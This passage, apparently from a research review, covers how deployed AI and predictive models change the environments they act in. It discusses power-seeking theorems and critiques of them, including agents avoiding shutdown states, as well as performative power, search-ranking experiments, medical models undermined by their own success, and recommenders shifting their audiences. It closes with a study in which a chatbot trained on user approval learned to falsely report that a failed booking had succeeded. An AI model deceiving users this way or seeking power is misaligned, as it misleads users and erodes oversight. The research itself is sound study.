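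Even where the property holds, it concerns the agent's return, not whether the world is still inside the uncertainty set. If the engineers in the example had allowed for resistance of up to 0.8, the guarantee would still hold at a = 3, even though the policy would be self-undermining. If they had allowed for only 0.1, the guarantee would lapse at a = 0.4, long before more exploitation stopped increasing the agent's return.

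### Two kinds of skill

In the example, we can measure an agent's skill at the old task by the highest level of exploitation it can manage. An agent that trusts its training-time model always exploits at that level, because the model predicts that exploitation at level a will return a. If the agent can manage level 1, it earns 0.75, and if it improves to level 2, it earns 1. Further improvement reduces its return, to 0.75 at level 3 and to a loss of 1.25 at level 5.

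An agent that foresees the reaction stops at 2, even if it could go further. For such an agent, more skill at the old task raises resistance to at most 0.5. Whether reactions grow with capability therefore depends on which grows faster, the agent's skill at the old task or its skill at foreseeing reactions.

Partial foresight may not help much. An agent that expects only half of the true reaction maximises a − 0.125a², so it chooses a = 4 and earns nothing. An agent that expects twice the true reaction chooses a = 1 and earns 0.75. In this example, underestimating the reaction reduces the agent's earnings much more than overestimating it by the same factor.

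Perfect foresight lets the agent get the best return available, but it doesn't correct the engineers' training-time model. At a = 2, that model still predicts a return of 2, while the agent earns 1. Foresight can also give an agent a reason to change its surroundings more. Suppose it could sign its counterparties to long contracts that halve their resistance to 0.125a. Its best return would rise from 1 to 2, so it would pay up to 1 for the contracts. An agent that expected no resistance would have no reason to buy them.

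### The argument from options

The contracts are an example of a more general reason to expect capable agents to reshape their surroundings, which is that control over the future is useful for many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of this for finite Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

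V* is the best return any policy can achieve from s, and the formula averages it over possible reward functions. It leaves out R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the total into roughly an average per step.

In their illustration, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down for good. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, because the agent can either stay there or move to a second state and stay in that one.

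Their theorems then compare actions by shuffling rewards among states. If the futures available after going right include a copy of those available after going left, every assignment of rewards that favours left has a counterpart that favours right. Going right is therefore optimal for at least as many shuffles as going left, provided no other action at that point leads to the same states. For a very patient agent, a looser condition is enough to show that, for any given resting state, the agent avoids ending up there under most shuffles. If it can come to rest in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, shutdown is best in only one shuffle out of ten.

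The proofs assume that the environment is finite, that the agent observes all of it, and that the agent's policy is exactly optimal. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* relaxes the last two assumptions and covers a range of decision rules, including some that learn from interacting with an environment.

Capability matters to this argument because a more capable agent comes closer to optimal play and can reach more states. But the theorems compare two actions open to the same agent, not a weak agent with a strong one. They also hold the transition rule fixed, so an agent that keeps its options open changes only its state. To conclude that the rule changes, one has to assume that people respond when an agent gathers resources or resists being switched off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate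 resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

An incentive to keep options open can even make an agent more careful. In another example from the paper, a robot crosses a room that contains a vase. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer possible futures.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions what the shuffling shows. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. Defenders of the argument could accept this, but then engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that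 a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but then the number of states reveals little about what agents will do.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference merely by luck, and giving that person more crimes to choose from doesn't make them more likely to commit one. Training, however imperfect, doesn't shuffle values at random either. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad power-seeking.

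Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity. A much smaller change would take the world outside what a training-time model covers. An agent might cause such a change by persuading a few large customers to sign exclusive contracts. But the objection about shuffling also applies to the weaker claim that agents will cause these smaller changes, because whether an agent wants those contracts depends on the goals its training gave it.

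*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more favourable assessment, without assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this often fails to predict what an agent will do, because many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, a harbour and a mine each make possible some things that the other does not. The prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since an option that makes nearly every outcome possible ranks above almost any other. The argument from options therefore gets stronger with capability, but mostly at a level of control far above what a sales agent or a recommender system has.

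### Reactions to better systems in experiments

A few experiments have varied how good an AI system is and measured how people responded. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a helpful reaction in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image by writing at least ten prompts for an image generator. They randomly assigned each participant either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3, and participants did not know which they had. Those with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer on average, and the difference grew over successive attempts.

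The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which separates the direct and indirect terms much as the chain rule does. On a measure of similarity to the target, DALL-E 3 users beat DALL-E 2 users by 0.0164. The better generator accounted for 0.0084 of this when the prompts stayed the same, and the users' new prompts accounted for 0.0079. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no significant benefit on DALL-E 2. An engineer who tested the new model only on the old log of prompts would have missed about half of the improvement. Underestimating the improvement is a harmless error here, and Proposition A.4 does not apply because its fourth assumption fails.

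Reactions to a better system can also do harm. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. Some got recommendations from an algorithm that was about 85 percent accurate, and others from one that was about 75 percent accurate. The recruiters with the better algorithm made less accurate decisions. They spent less time and effort on the applications and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. More experienced recruiters drove the effect.

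Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. A recruiter sees the algorithm's signal and can either follow it or check the application. Checking always reveals the right answer but lowers the recruiter's payoff, so it is worthwhile only if the signal leaves enough doubt. The table applies the model to a case where half of the candidates are good, a right decision is worth 1 and checking subtracts 0.2.

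| Accuracy of the algorithm alone | Share of decisions made without checking | Accuracy of recruiter and algorithm together |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 10% | 98.6% |
| 82% | 61% | 95.7% |
| 98% | 97% | 99.4% |

The reaction grows with capability throughout the table, but the damage is greatest for an algorithm that is good enough to trust and still makes a fair number of mistakes. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that assuming checks never fail makes the weak algorithm look better than it would be in practice.

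People thus put in more effort with the better image generator and less with the better hiring algorithm. The model in Jahani and colleagues allows for both. Let θ be the system's capability, s the user's skill and k the cost of a unit of effort. The best amount of effort is then ln(θs/k)/(θs). Jahani and colleagues describe this amount as rising with θ, but it rises only until θs reaches about 2.7k. Up to that point, a better tool makes extra effort more worthwhile, and beyond it, a better tool makes effort less necessary. For a user with s = 1 and k = 0.1, the best amount rises from 3.5 units at θ = 0.2 to 3.7 at θ = 0.27, then falls to 2.3 at θ = 1.

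Research on political persuasion suggests that larger models do not always have much larger effects. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. Persuasiveness rose with model size, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, and models soon reach the point where they can't improve at either.

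*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) again finds that larger models persuade more when their later training is held constant, but suggests that differences in later training may matter more than size. Both studies test models much weaker than those of late 2026, and size is only a rough measure of capability. They do show that two models of similar size can differ in how much they persuade people, so a developer's choices about later training may affect the reaction more than the next increase in size.

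Tasks also differ in how much they expose an agent to other people. If resistance in the earlier example were 0.01a instead of 0.25a, the deployed return would keep rising until a = 50. For a theorem prover working with a proof checker, this coefficient is effectively zero. In such tasks, an agent can become far more capable without provoking a significant reaction.

### Separating capability from reach

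Capable systems tend to attract more users, so comparing successful products with unsuccessful ones mixes the effect of capability with the effect of reach. Suppose, as in the earlier sales example, that acceptance falls by 0.4m when a weak agent has reach m, and by 0.8m when a strong agent has the same reach.

| | Reach 5% | Reach 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Strong agent | 0.04 | 0.20 |

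The drop is 0.20 for a strong, popular agent and 0.02 for a weak, obscure one. Capability doubles the drop and reach multiplies it by five, so comparing only these two agents could lead someone to attribute too much of the difference to capability.

To fill in all four cells, researchers would need many separate markets, so that reactions in one did not spread to another. They would randomly assign each market a weak or strong agent and, independently, a small or large share of interactions for that agent to handle. They would measure how counterparties respond to the same offer in every market, rather than the agent's earnings, which also reflect how well it bargains. They would also test the agent's skill at the old task separately from its skill at foreseeing reactions, because a finding about "capability" could otherwise refer to either.

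None of the experiments above measures whether capability and reach amplify each other. They separate the two by varying the system's quality or size while each participant deals with only one system, but they capture only individual reactions over a short time. The image task lasted at most 25 minutes and the recruiters worked for about an hour, so participants had little chance to compare experiences, change suppliers or ask for new rules. Dell'Acqua also told recruiters how accurate their algorithm was, while Jahani and colleagues gave participants no such information. Some of the recruiters' reaction may therefore have been to the algorithm's advertised accuracy, which a company can change without changing the algorithm.

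## Do successful and widely used models wear out sooner?

Search engines, hospitals and investors have used predictive models for years, some on a very large scale, so their records can show slower and larger reactions than an hour-long experiment can. These models are simpler than agents because they only produce a number or a ranking for people or other programs to act on. But engineers fit them to past data in the same way, and using them can make that data out of date.

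A deployed model may get worse because of its success, if people act on its predictions and change the outcomes. It may also get worse because of wide use, if its many users together alter the conditions it depends on. Or it may age, becoming less accurate as conditions change for reasons unrelated to its use. In medicine, the clearest measurements of decline are of ageing, while the case for success as a cause rests mainly on theory and simulation. The best evidence that wide use matters comes from finance, and researchers still dispute how to interpret it.

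### How far can a deployer move people?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a measure of a firm's influence over the people who use its system. Performative power is the largest average change that the firm could cause in those people by changing its algorithm:

P = the maximum, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

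Here z(u) is participant u's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. Suppose the participants are three viewers of a video site, and z is the number of minutes a day each spends on one genre. One change to the recommendations would move the viewers by 10, 0 and 20 minutes, and another would move each of them by 5. The averages are 10 and 5, so if the site has no other options, its performative power is 10 minutes. Response strength is the movement per unit of change in the policy, whereas performative power is the average movement from the most effective change available.

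A firm with little performative power gets much the same data whichever model it deploys. Hardt and colleagues prove that such a firm gains little by anticipating how people will react to its model. If it fits a model to past data, its loss after deployment is at most 4LP above the lowest loss that any of its models could achieve, where P is its performative power and L is how fast the loss can change as the data change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare firms with low and high performative power to price takers and price makers in economics. A farmer with a few sacks of wheat accepts the market price, but a company that buys half the harvest changes it.

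By the same proof, if engineers test a new model on current data, the shift it causes can raise its loss after deployment by at most LP. With L = 1 and P = 0.02, a model with a tested loss of 0.10 will have a loss of at most 0.12 after deployment, ignoring outside drift. Engineers who knew P could therefore allow for this shift in advance when making safety guarantees.

A firm with many users may still have little of this kind of power if those users can easily leave. In one model that Hardt and colleagues analyse, people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision, such as a loan, but they put in no more effort than the decision's extra value to them over their next best option. If one lender's loan is worth 10 to an applicant and a rival's is worth 9, the first lender can induce at most 1 unit of effort. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power falls to zero in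 equilibrium, even if each serves half the market.

### Many copies of one policy

Competition limits each firm's power when firms act separately. Hardt and colleagues consider C firms with the same objective and participants who each pick one firm at random. If one firm changes its model, a given participant's data stay the same with probability 1 − 1/C, so the firm has only 1/C of a monopoly's power. If all the firms act together, they have as much power as a monopoly.

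Copies of one policy can have the same combined effect without any agreement, because an update from the developer changes all of them at once. In the earlier sales example, the acceptance rate was 0.75 − 0.4m at reach m. Suppose a thousand sellers each have 0.1 percent of the market. If one of them tries the agent, acceptance falls to 0.7496, too little for the seller to notice. If all of them adopt it after equally successful trials, acceptance falls to 0.35. The trials were accurate, but no seller could have learned from them how far acceptance would fall once everyone adopted the agent.

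Separate owners also have different incentives from a monopoly. A monopoly can take the market's whole reaction into account and choose a performatively optimal model, the one that does best after people react to it. A small firm has no reason to do this, because its choice barely affects the market. Hardt and colleagues show that as the number of firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable model. Such a model is the best choice for the environment that its own use produces, but a different model, once in use, might produce an environment in which it does much better. Many small firms together can therefore change the market as much as a monopoly would, while none of them has a reason to prevent it.

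### Measurements from online search

Researchers can use the theory to turn existing measurements into lower bounds on performative power. Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015) compared search ads whose scores narrowly won the top position with ads whose scores narrowly missed it. The top position brought 0.0048 more clicks per impression (one showing of an ad). Since a search engine can swap the top two ads, Hardt and colleagues conclude that its performative power is at least 0.0048, provided that the ads one viewer sees don't affect what another viewer clicks. Ads in the second position got 0.02326 clicks per impression, so the top position raised clicks by about 21 percent.

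*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how a search result's position affects clicks, without any help from the search engines. The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged results pages before the user saw them. For each search, it chose at random between the original page and several altered versions, some with two results swapped and others with advertisements or shopping boxes hidden. The rearrangement took about 40 milliseconds, too fast for users to notice. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google. The researchers discarded data from each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently just after joining the study.

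Google's first result got 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when the extension moved it down one place, a 44 percent drop. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. The effect was larger still on pages where Google would normally show a shopping box. For those pages, the researchers compared the ordinary page with versions without the box, or without both the box and the advertisements.

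| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the first result loses |
|---|---|
| Add the shopping box | 23% |
| Add the box and advertisements | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add the box and advertisements, and move the result down one place | 66% |

These pages made up only 3.2 percent of the data, and the participants were people the researchers knew or contacted personally. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, in its competition case over how Google displayed its own shopping service.

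Search engines therefore have considerable power over what people click, but nothing in the experiment suggests that their rankings wear out. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so a search engine that ranked a weaker result first would still see its choice supported by its click data. This is why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the rankings they tried as close to performatively stable. Relevance also mattered, since Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than its second or third choice did when placed there.

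The experiment also shows that the effect on each search need not grow with reach. Bing accounted for only 1.1 percent of the clicks, but moving its first result down seemed to have an even larger effect than on Google, though the margin of error was wide. Because Google's reach is much greater, a similar change there redirects far more traffic in total.

A training-time model can also cover a large effect. Engineers have known for decades that people favour results near the top of the page, and they often correct for this when they train on click data. It would be harder to include slower reactions, such as users losing trust in the results or website owners rewriting their pages to rank higher. The experiment could not detect these because it assumed that one altered page would not affect a user's later searches, and the researchers kept the changes small to make this assumption hold. An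 earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

### When drivers follow the same advice

A model's reach matters more directly when its users get in one another's way. Suppose a side street saves a driver 4 minutes when it is empty, and every 100 extra cars an hour add 1 minute to the trip. An app that sends 50 drivers an hour down the street saves each of them 3.5 minutes. A more popular app that gives the same advice to 400 drivers an hour saves them nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly note that a new traffic-forecasting service with fewer users would affect traffic less than an established one does.

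An app that observes live traffic can include this kind of congestion in its model, but it is less likely to model how a town council will respond. In December 2017 *The New York Times* reported that Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, planned to close 60 streets to non-residents during rush hour because navigation apps were sending commuters through them. A closure changes the transition rule, since a turn that used to save time now risks a fine. The apps' wide use probably prompted the plan, because a town has little reason to close its streets over a shortcut that only a few drivers know. But the number of closed streets measures the town's reaction, not how much traffic the apps added, and some of those commuters might have left a congested highway anyway.

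### Victims of their own success

Doctors use prognostic models to estimate how likely a patient is to die, develop kidney failure or have some other outcome. In *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that these models will appear to fail when they help doctors prevent the outcomes they predict. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate this with a hypothetical model that flags a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. When the hospital compares predictions with outcomes, it counts this one as a false alarm.

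The size of the apparent error depends on how often doctors act on a flag and how well the treatment works. Suppose that without extra treatment, 60 of every 100 flagged patients and 10 of every 100 other patients would have the event.

| Flags that doctors act on | Events that treatment prevents | Events per 100 flagged patients | Apparent overestimate of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 54 | 1.1 times |
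| 80% | 50% | 36 | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 90% | 17 | 3.6 times |
| 100% | 90% | 6 | 10 times |

In the last row, flagged patients do better than unflagged patients, so the model seems to rank patients backwards. But its predictions of what would happen without extra treatment are as accurate as before. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore recommend recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they usually do, a drop in accuracy may be a reason to use the model more widely.

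The mechanism operates only if people can act effectively on the warning. Schools across Wisconsin used an early-warning system for dropout, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a test of it. If the warnings led to effective help, a prediction that a student would drop out should make that outcome less likely. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo and colleagues (2023) found that the system ranked students accurately by risk, but they could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation. A model may therefore be accurate and widely used without changing the outcomes it predicts.

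### When engineers retrain on the altered outcomes

A hospital that finds its model overestimating risk may retrain it on recent patients. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain why this can be dangerous. In their analogy, a high estimated risk of flu leads to widespread vaccination, so fewer people fall ill. Anyone who re-estimates the risk from the new data may conclude that vaccination is unnecessary. Similarly, suppose doctors take patients off a drug because a risk score shows that it increases emergency admissions. A new score fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger.

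An invented example shows what can happen when hospitals keep replacing a score in this way. Patients of a certain kind have a 60 percent risk of some event without treatment and a 10 percent risk with it, and doctors treat anyone whose score is above 30 percent. The first model gives these patients a score of 60 percent, so doctors treat them and 10 percent have the event. The second model, trained on these results, gives similar patients a score of 10 percent, so doctors leave them untreated and 60 percent have the event. The third model gives a score of 60 percent again. Every model is accurate for the data its engineers had, but every second group of patients goes without treatment.

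Liley and colleagues prove that a similar oscillation between two values can occur when doctors respond gradually to the score, provided that risk falls steeply enough as the score rises. If doctors respond more weakly, the scores can settle, but each score then predicts risk given doctors' reaction to that same score. A doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment may do too little. Better statistical methods do not necessarily help. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which each new fitting method would be an improvement if nobody intervened, but the models perform progressively worse in use.

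ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises an attempt by Vaid and colleagues to estimate how large such effects could be. They used data from 130,000 critical care admissions and simulated what would happen as hospitals introduced models that predict death or acute kidney injury within five days. They considered three scenarios:

- A hospital uses a mortality model and retrains it once. The model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, which is the share of patients without the event whom it correctly leaves unflagged.
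- A hospital uses a kidney model and then builds a mortality model from the resulting data. The mortality model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity.
- A hospital introduces both models together. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1 to 28 percent.

The researchers used real admissions but simulated the effects of deployment, so their results show how much damage is plausible, not how often it happens in hospitals. The kidney model's effect on the mortality model shows that successful use of one model can make another less accurate. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" and extends the conclusion to predictive models outside medicine, although the simulation covered only intensive care.

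### How fast do models age without anyone's help?

To tell whether a model declined because of its success, we need to know how much it would have declined anyway. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes two long records of model performance that help estimate this. In the first, Davis and colleagues built several models of kidney injury from the 2003 records of United States veterans' hospitals and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. Over the same period, the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent.

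Davis and colleagues tested the models on old records, so no doctor could have acted on the predictions. The decline was entirely due to changes the models didn't cause. Yet it shows the same pattern that Lenert and colleagues attribute to success, with fewer events than the model predicts. A hospital whose deployed model comes to overestimate risk by a fifth over nine years therefore has no particular reason to credit the model with preventing events.

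The second record is of EuroSCORE, a model that estimates a heart surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital. The record covers 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | Average predicted mortality | Actual mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% |

EuroSCORE overestimated mortality by a factor of about 1.4 at the start and 2.7 at the end. The model's age probably explains much of this. Anaesthesia, surgery and care after operations improved, which may have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. Predicted mortality would then rise while actual mortality fell. Some surgeons may also have used EuroSCORE to choose patients or plan their care, but we cannot separate that effect from general progress using the totals.

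Drift from outside causes, unrelated to a model's success, can also be sudden. According to ACP Internist, changes in patients and care during the first wave of COVID-19 altered the pattern of sepsis alerts, and one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off.

Researchers could separate the causes by giving only some hospitals or teams, chosen at random, access to a model. Drift from outside causes would affect both groups, so any difference in patients' outcomes would be due to the model. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but note that they can take years, by which time the model may need replacing.

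### Why accuracy is a poor measure of wear

So far, a model has counted as worn out when its predictions no longer match events. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's predictions can match events even when using the model harms patients. In the paper's main example, a medical centre has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with a certain kind of advanced cancer. It wants to treat fewer people, so it builds a model of six-month survival and reserves treatment for patients with the highest predicted chance of surviving. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and the centre stops treating them. But these patients had benefited most from radiotherapy, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it. Without treatment they die even sooner,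 which makes the model's predictions look more accurate.

The opposite can happen when doctors use a model to give extra treatment to people at high risk. The table illustrates both cases with invented numbers. The AUC measures accuracy as the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In each case, treatment changes for half of the patients.

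| | Withdrawing radiotherapy from fast-growing tumours | Giving preventive drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome in this group before | 50% survive | 40% have a heart attack |
| Outcome in this group after | 30% survive | 20% have a heart attack |
| Outcome in the other group throughout | 70% survive | 10% have a heart attack |
| AUC before | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AUC after | 0.70 | 0.60 |

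A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the model that shortened lives and withdraw the one that prevented heart attacks. The AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move apart and falls when they move closer together, whether or not patients are better off. To interpret a change in the AUC, the hospital also needs to know whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and whom it was treating before it adopted the model.

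Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result, that a model useful for choosing treatments cannot stay calibrated once doctors start using it. Calibration means, for example, that 30 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent have the event. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the event rate for each kind of patient cannot have changed, because the predictions have not changed. The model must therefore have left treatment as it was, or changed it only for patients to whom it made no difference.

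Their results assume a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature of the patient and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They support the theory with numerical experiments, not patient data. Even these simple cases show that lasting accuracy is not evidence of safety. Balcarcel and colleagues describe how retraining can entrench the harm, using a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients a 9 percent chance of surviving severe lung failure. The hospital reserves an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10 percent chance, so the transplant patients die without it, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. The model could meet a guarantee about predictive accuracy throughout and still violate one about survival.

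### When investors learn about a signal

In finance, publication provides a rough test of whether wider use makes a model wear out sooner. Academics publish signals that would have predicted stock returns in the past, such as a company's recent growth or the ratio of its book value to its share price. Publication lets many more investors trade on a signal without changing the signal's quality. If they all buy the same undervalued shares, they push up the prices and leave less profit for anyone who buys later.

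McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, compared the returns of 97 published signals over three periods: the years the original researchers analysed, the years between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the first period, returns were 26 percent lower in the second and 58 percent lower in the third.

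The first drop came before publication, so readers of the article cannot have caused it. Researchers who try many signals tend to publish those that worked best, and some of these worked partly by luck. McLean and Pontiff treat 26 percent as an upper limit on this effect, and attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the signals from publications.

Other work makes that attribution less certain. Chordia, Subrahmanyam and Tong (2014) had already found that returns from well-known signals roughly halved after American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar, in a period when trading became much cheaper, so signals published around that time might have declined anyway. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann searched 29,000 accounting ratios for those that had predicted returns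 in the past. These kept about half their predictive power in later years, much the same as signals from academic journals. Since no article had drawn investors' attention to most of these ratios, luck in the original sample and general changes in the market may explain more of the decline than McLean and Pontiff allowed.

Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, examined 241 signals in 39 countries and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. This counts against the idea that publication alone wears signals out, because investors everywhere could read the same journals. The amount of money following a signal could still explain the result if, as Jacobs and Müller suggest, barriers to trading kept investors from exploiting the signals in other countries.

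McLean and Pontiff also found that signals with higher returns in the original sample declined more after publication. Those returns may have attracted more investors. But signals whose high returns were partly luck would also decline more, even if nobody traded on them.

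## How have users, institutions and other agents changed around language-model systems?

Language models interact with people in far more situations than a hospital's risk score does, so their effects on people should be easier to find. Plenty of evidence shows that people react to them. But a safety guarantee lapses through self-caused shift only if the environment has changed, the system caused the change, and the system performs worse or less safely as a result. Many studies establish that something changed and some establish the cause, but very few measure whether the system's performance or safety declined.

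Trivedi and colleagues divide the reactions into those of users, institutions and other algorithms. They argue that all three will adapt, but do not measure how much.

### Recommenders that change their audience

Research on users' reactions began with recommender systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Suppose a news site judges its recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can score better by making better predictions or by making the audience more predictable. Inflammatory articles might drive moderate readers away, and might also change what the remaining readers like.

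Krueger and colleagues tested when a learning algorithm would exploit such a shift against its designers' intentions, using a game in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 away from the next. A learner that cares only about the current reward should therefore always defect, although it would get more reward in the long run by cooperating. Cooperation stands for giving up reward now to change the environment in a way that increases later reward, which the designers do not want the learner to do.

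Ordinary learners nearly always defected, as intended. Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this method added, each learner still optimised only its current reward, but learners that happened to cooperate had better scores when they were compared, so cooperation often spread, especially in large populations. Moving learners between copies of the environment mostly prevented this, because each learner's cooperation then benefited a different learner.

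In a simulated news site, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed the audience faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused extra change only when accuracy was above 60 percent, which suggests that a learner must be fairly capable to exploit changes in its audience. Moving learners around did not help much in this simulation.

The researchers programmed the simulated readers to become more interested in whatever they saw, so these results are not evidence about real audiences. But as with the radiotherapy model, someone monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

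### When the system changes what people want

If a system can change people's preferences, it becomes unclear what good performance means. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this case. The dynamic-reward version adds a variable θ for everything about a person that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The probabilities of the next state and the next θ depend on the current state, the current θ and the system's action. Each θ has its own reward function, so a person can judge the same event differently after θ changes.

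Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The same comparison distinguishes shifts the system causes from drift with outside causes.

Including θ in the model makes the person's reaction an ordinary transition, but it does not settle which version of the person should judge the result. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth +100. If doing nothing earns 0, then showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

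−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

which is positive from the third step onwards. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him, although he objected at the start. A guarantee that Bob's return will be at least some amount means little until someone decides which Bob does the counting.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
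|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any objection that the system manages to remove |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock people into old preferences, or lead them into a life they come to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still encourage influence |
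| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave the development of their preferences unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later rewards | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still encourage influence |
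| ParetoUD | That of every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than with no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

The first two rows matter most in practice. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommenders on engagement comes closest to real-time reward, and that the usual training of chatbots on human ratings comes close to final reward. The last row was their own attempt at a solution, but it fails for Bob because his original self objects to any exposure at all, so the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

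The argument is conceptual, and its examples are invented. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, so an AI assistant might too.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when its reward is the user's approval. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks for help with a booking and the booking tool fails. Users could not see the tool's output and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted the failure, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

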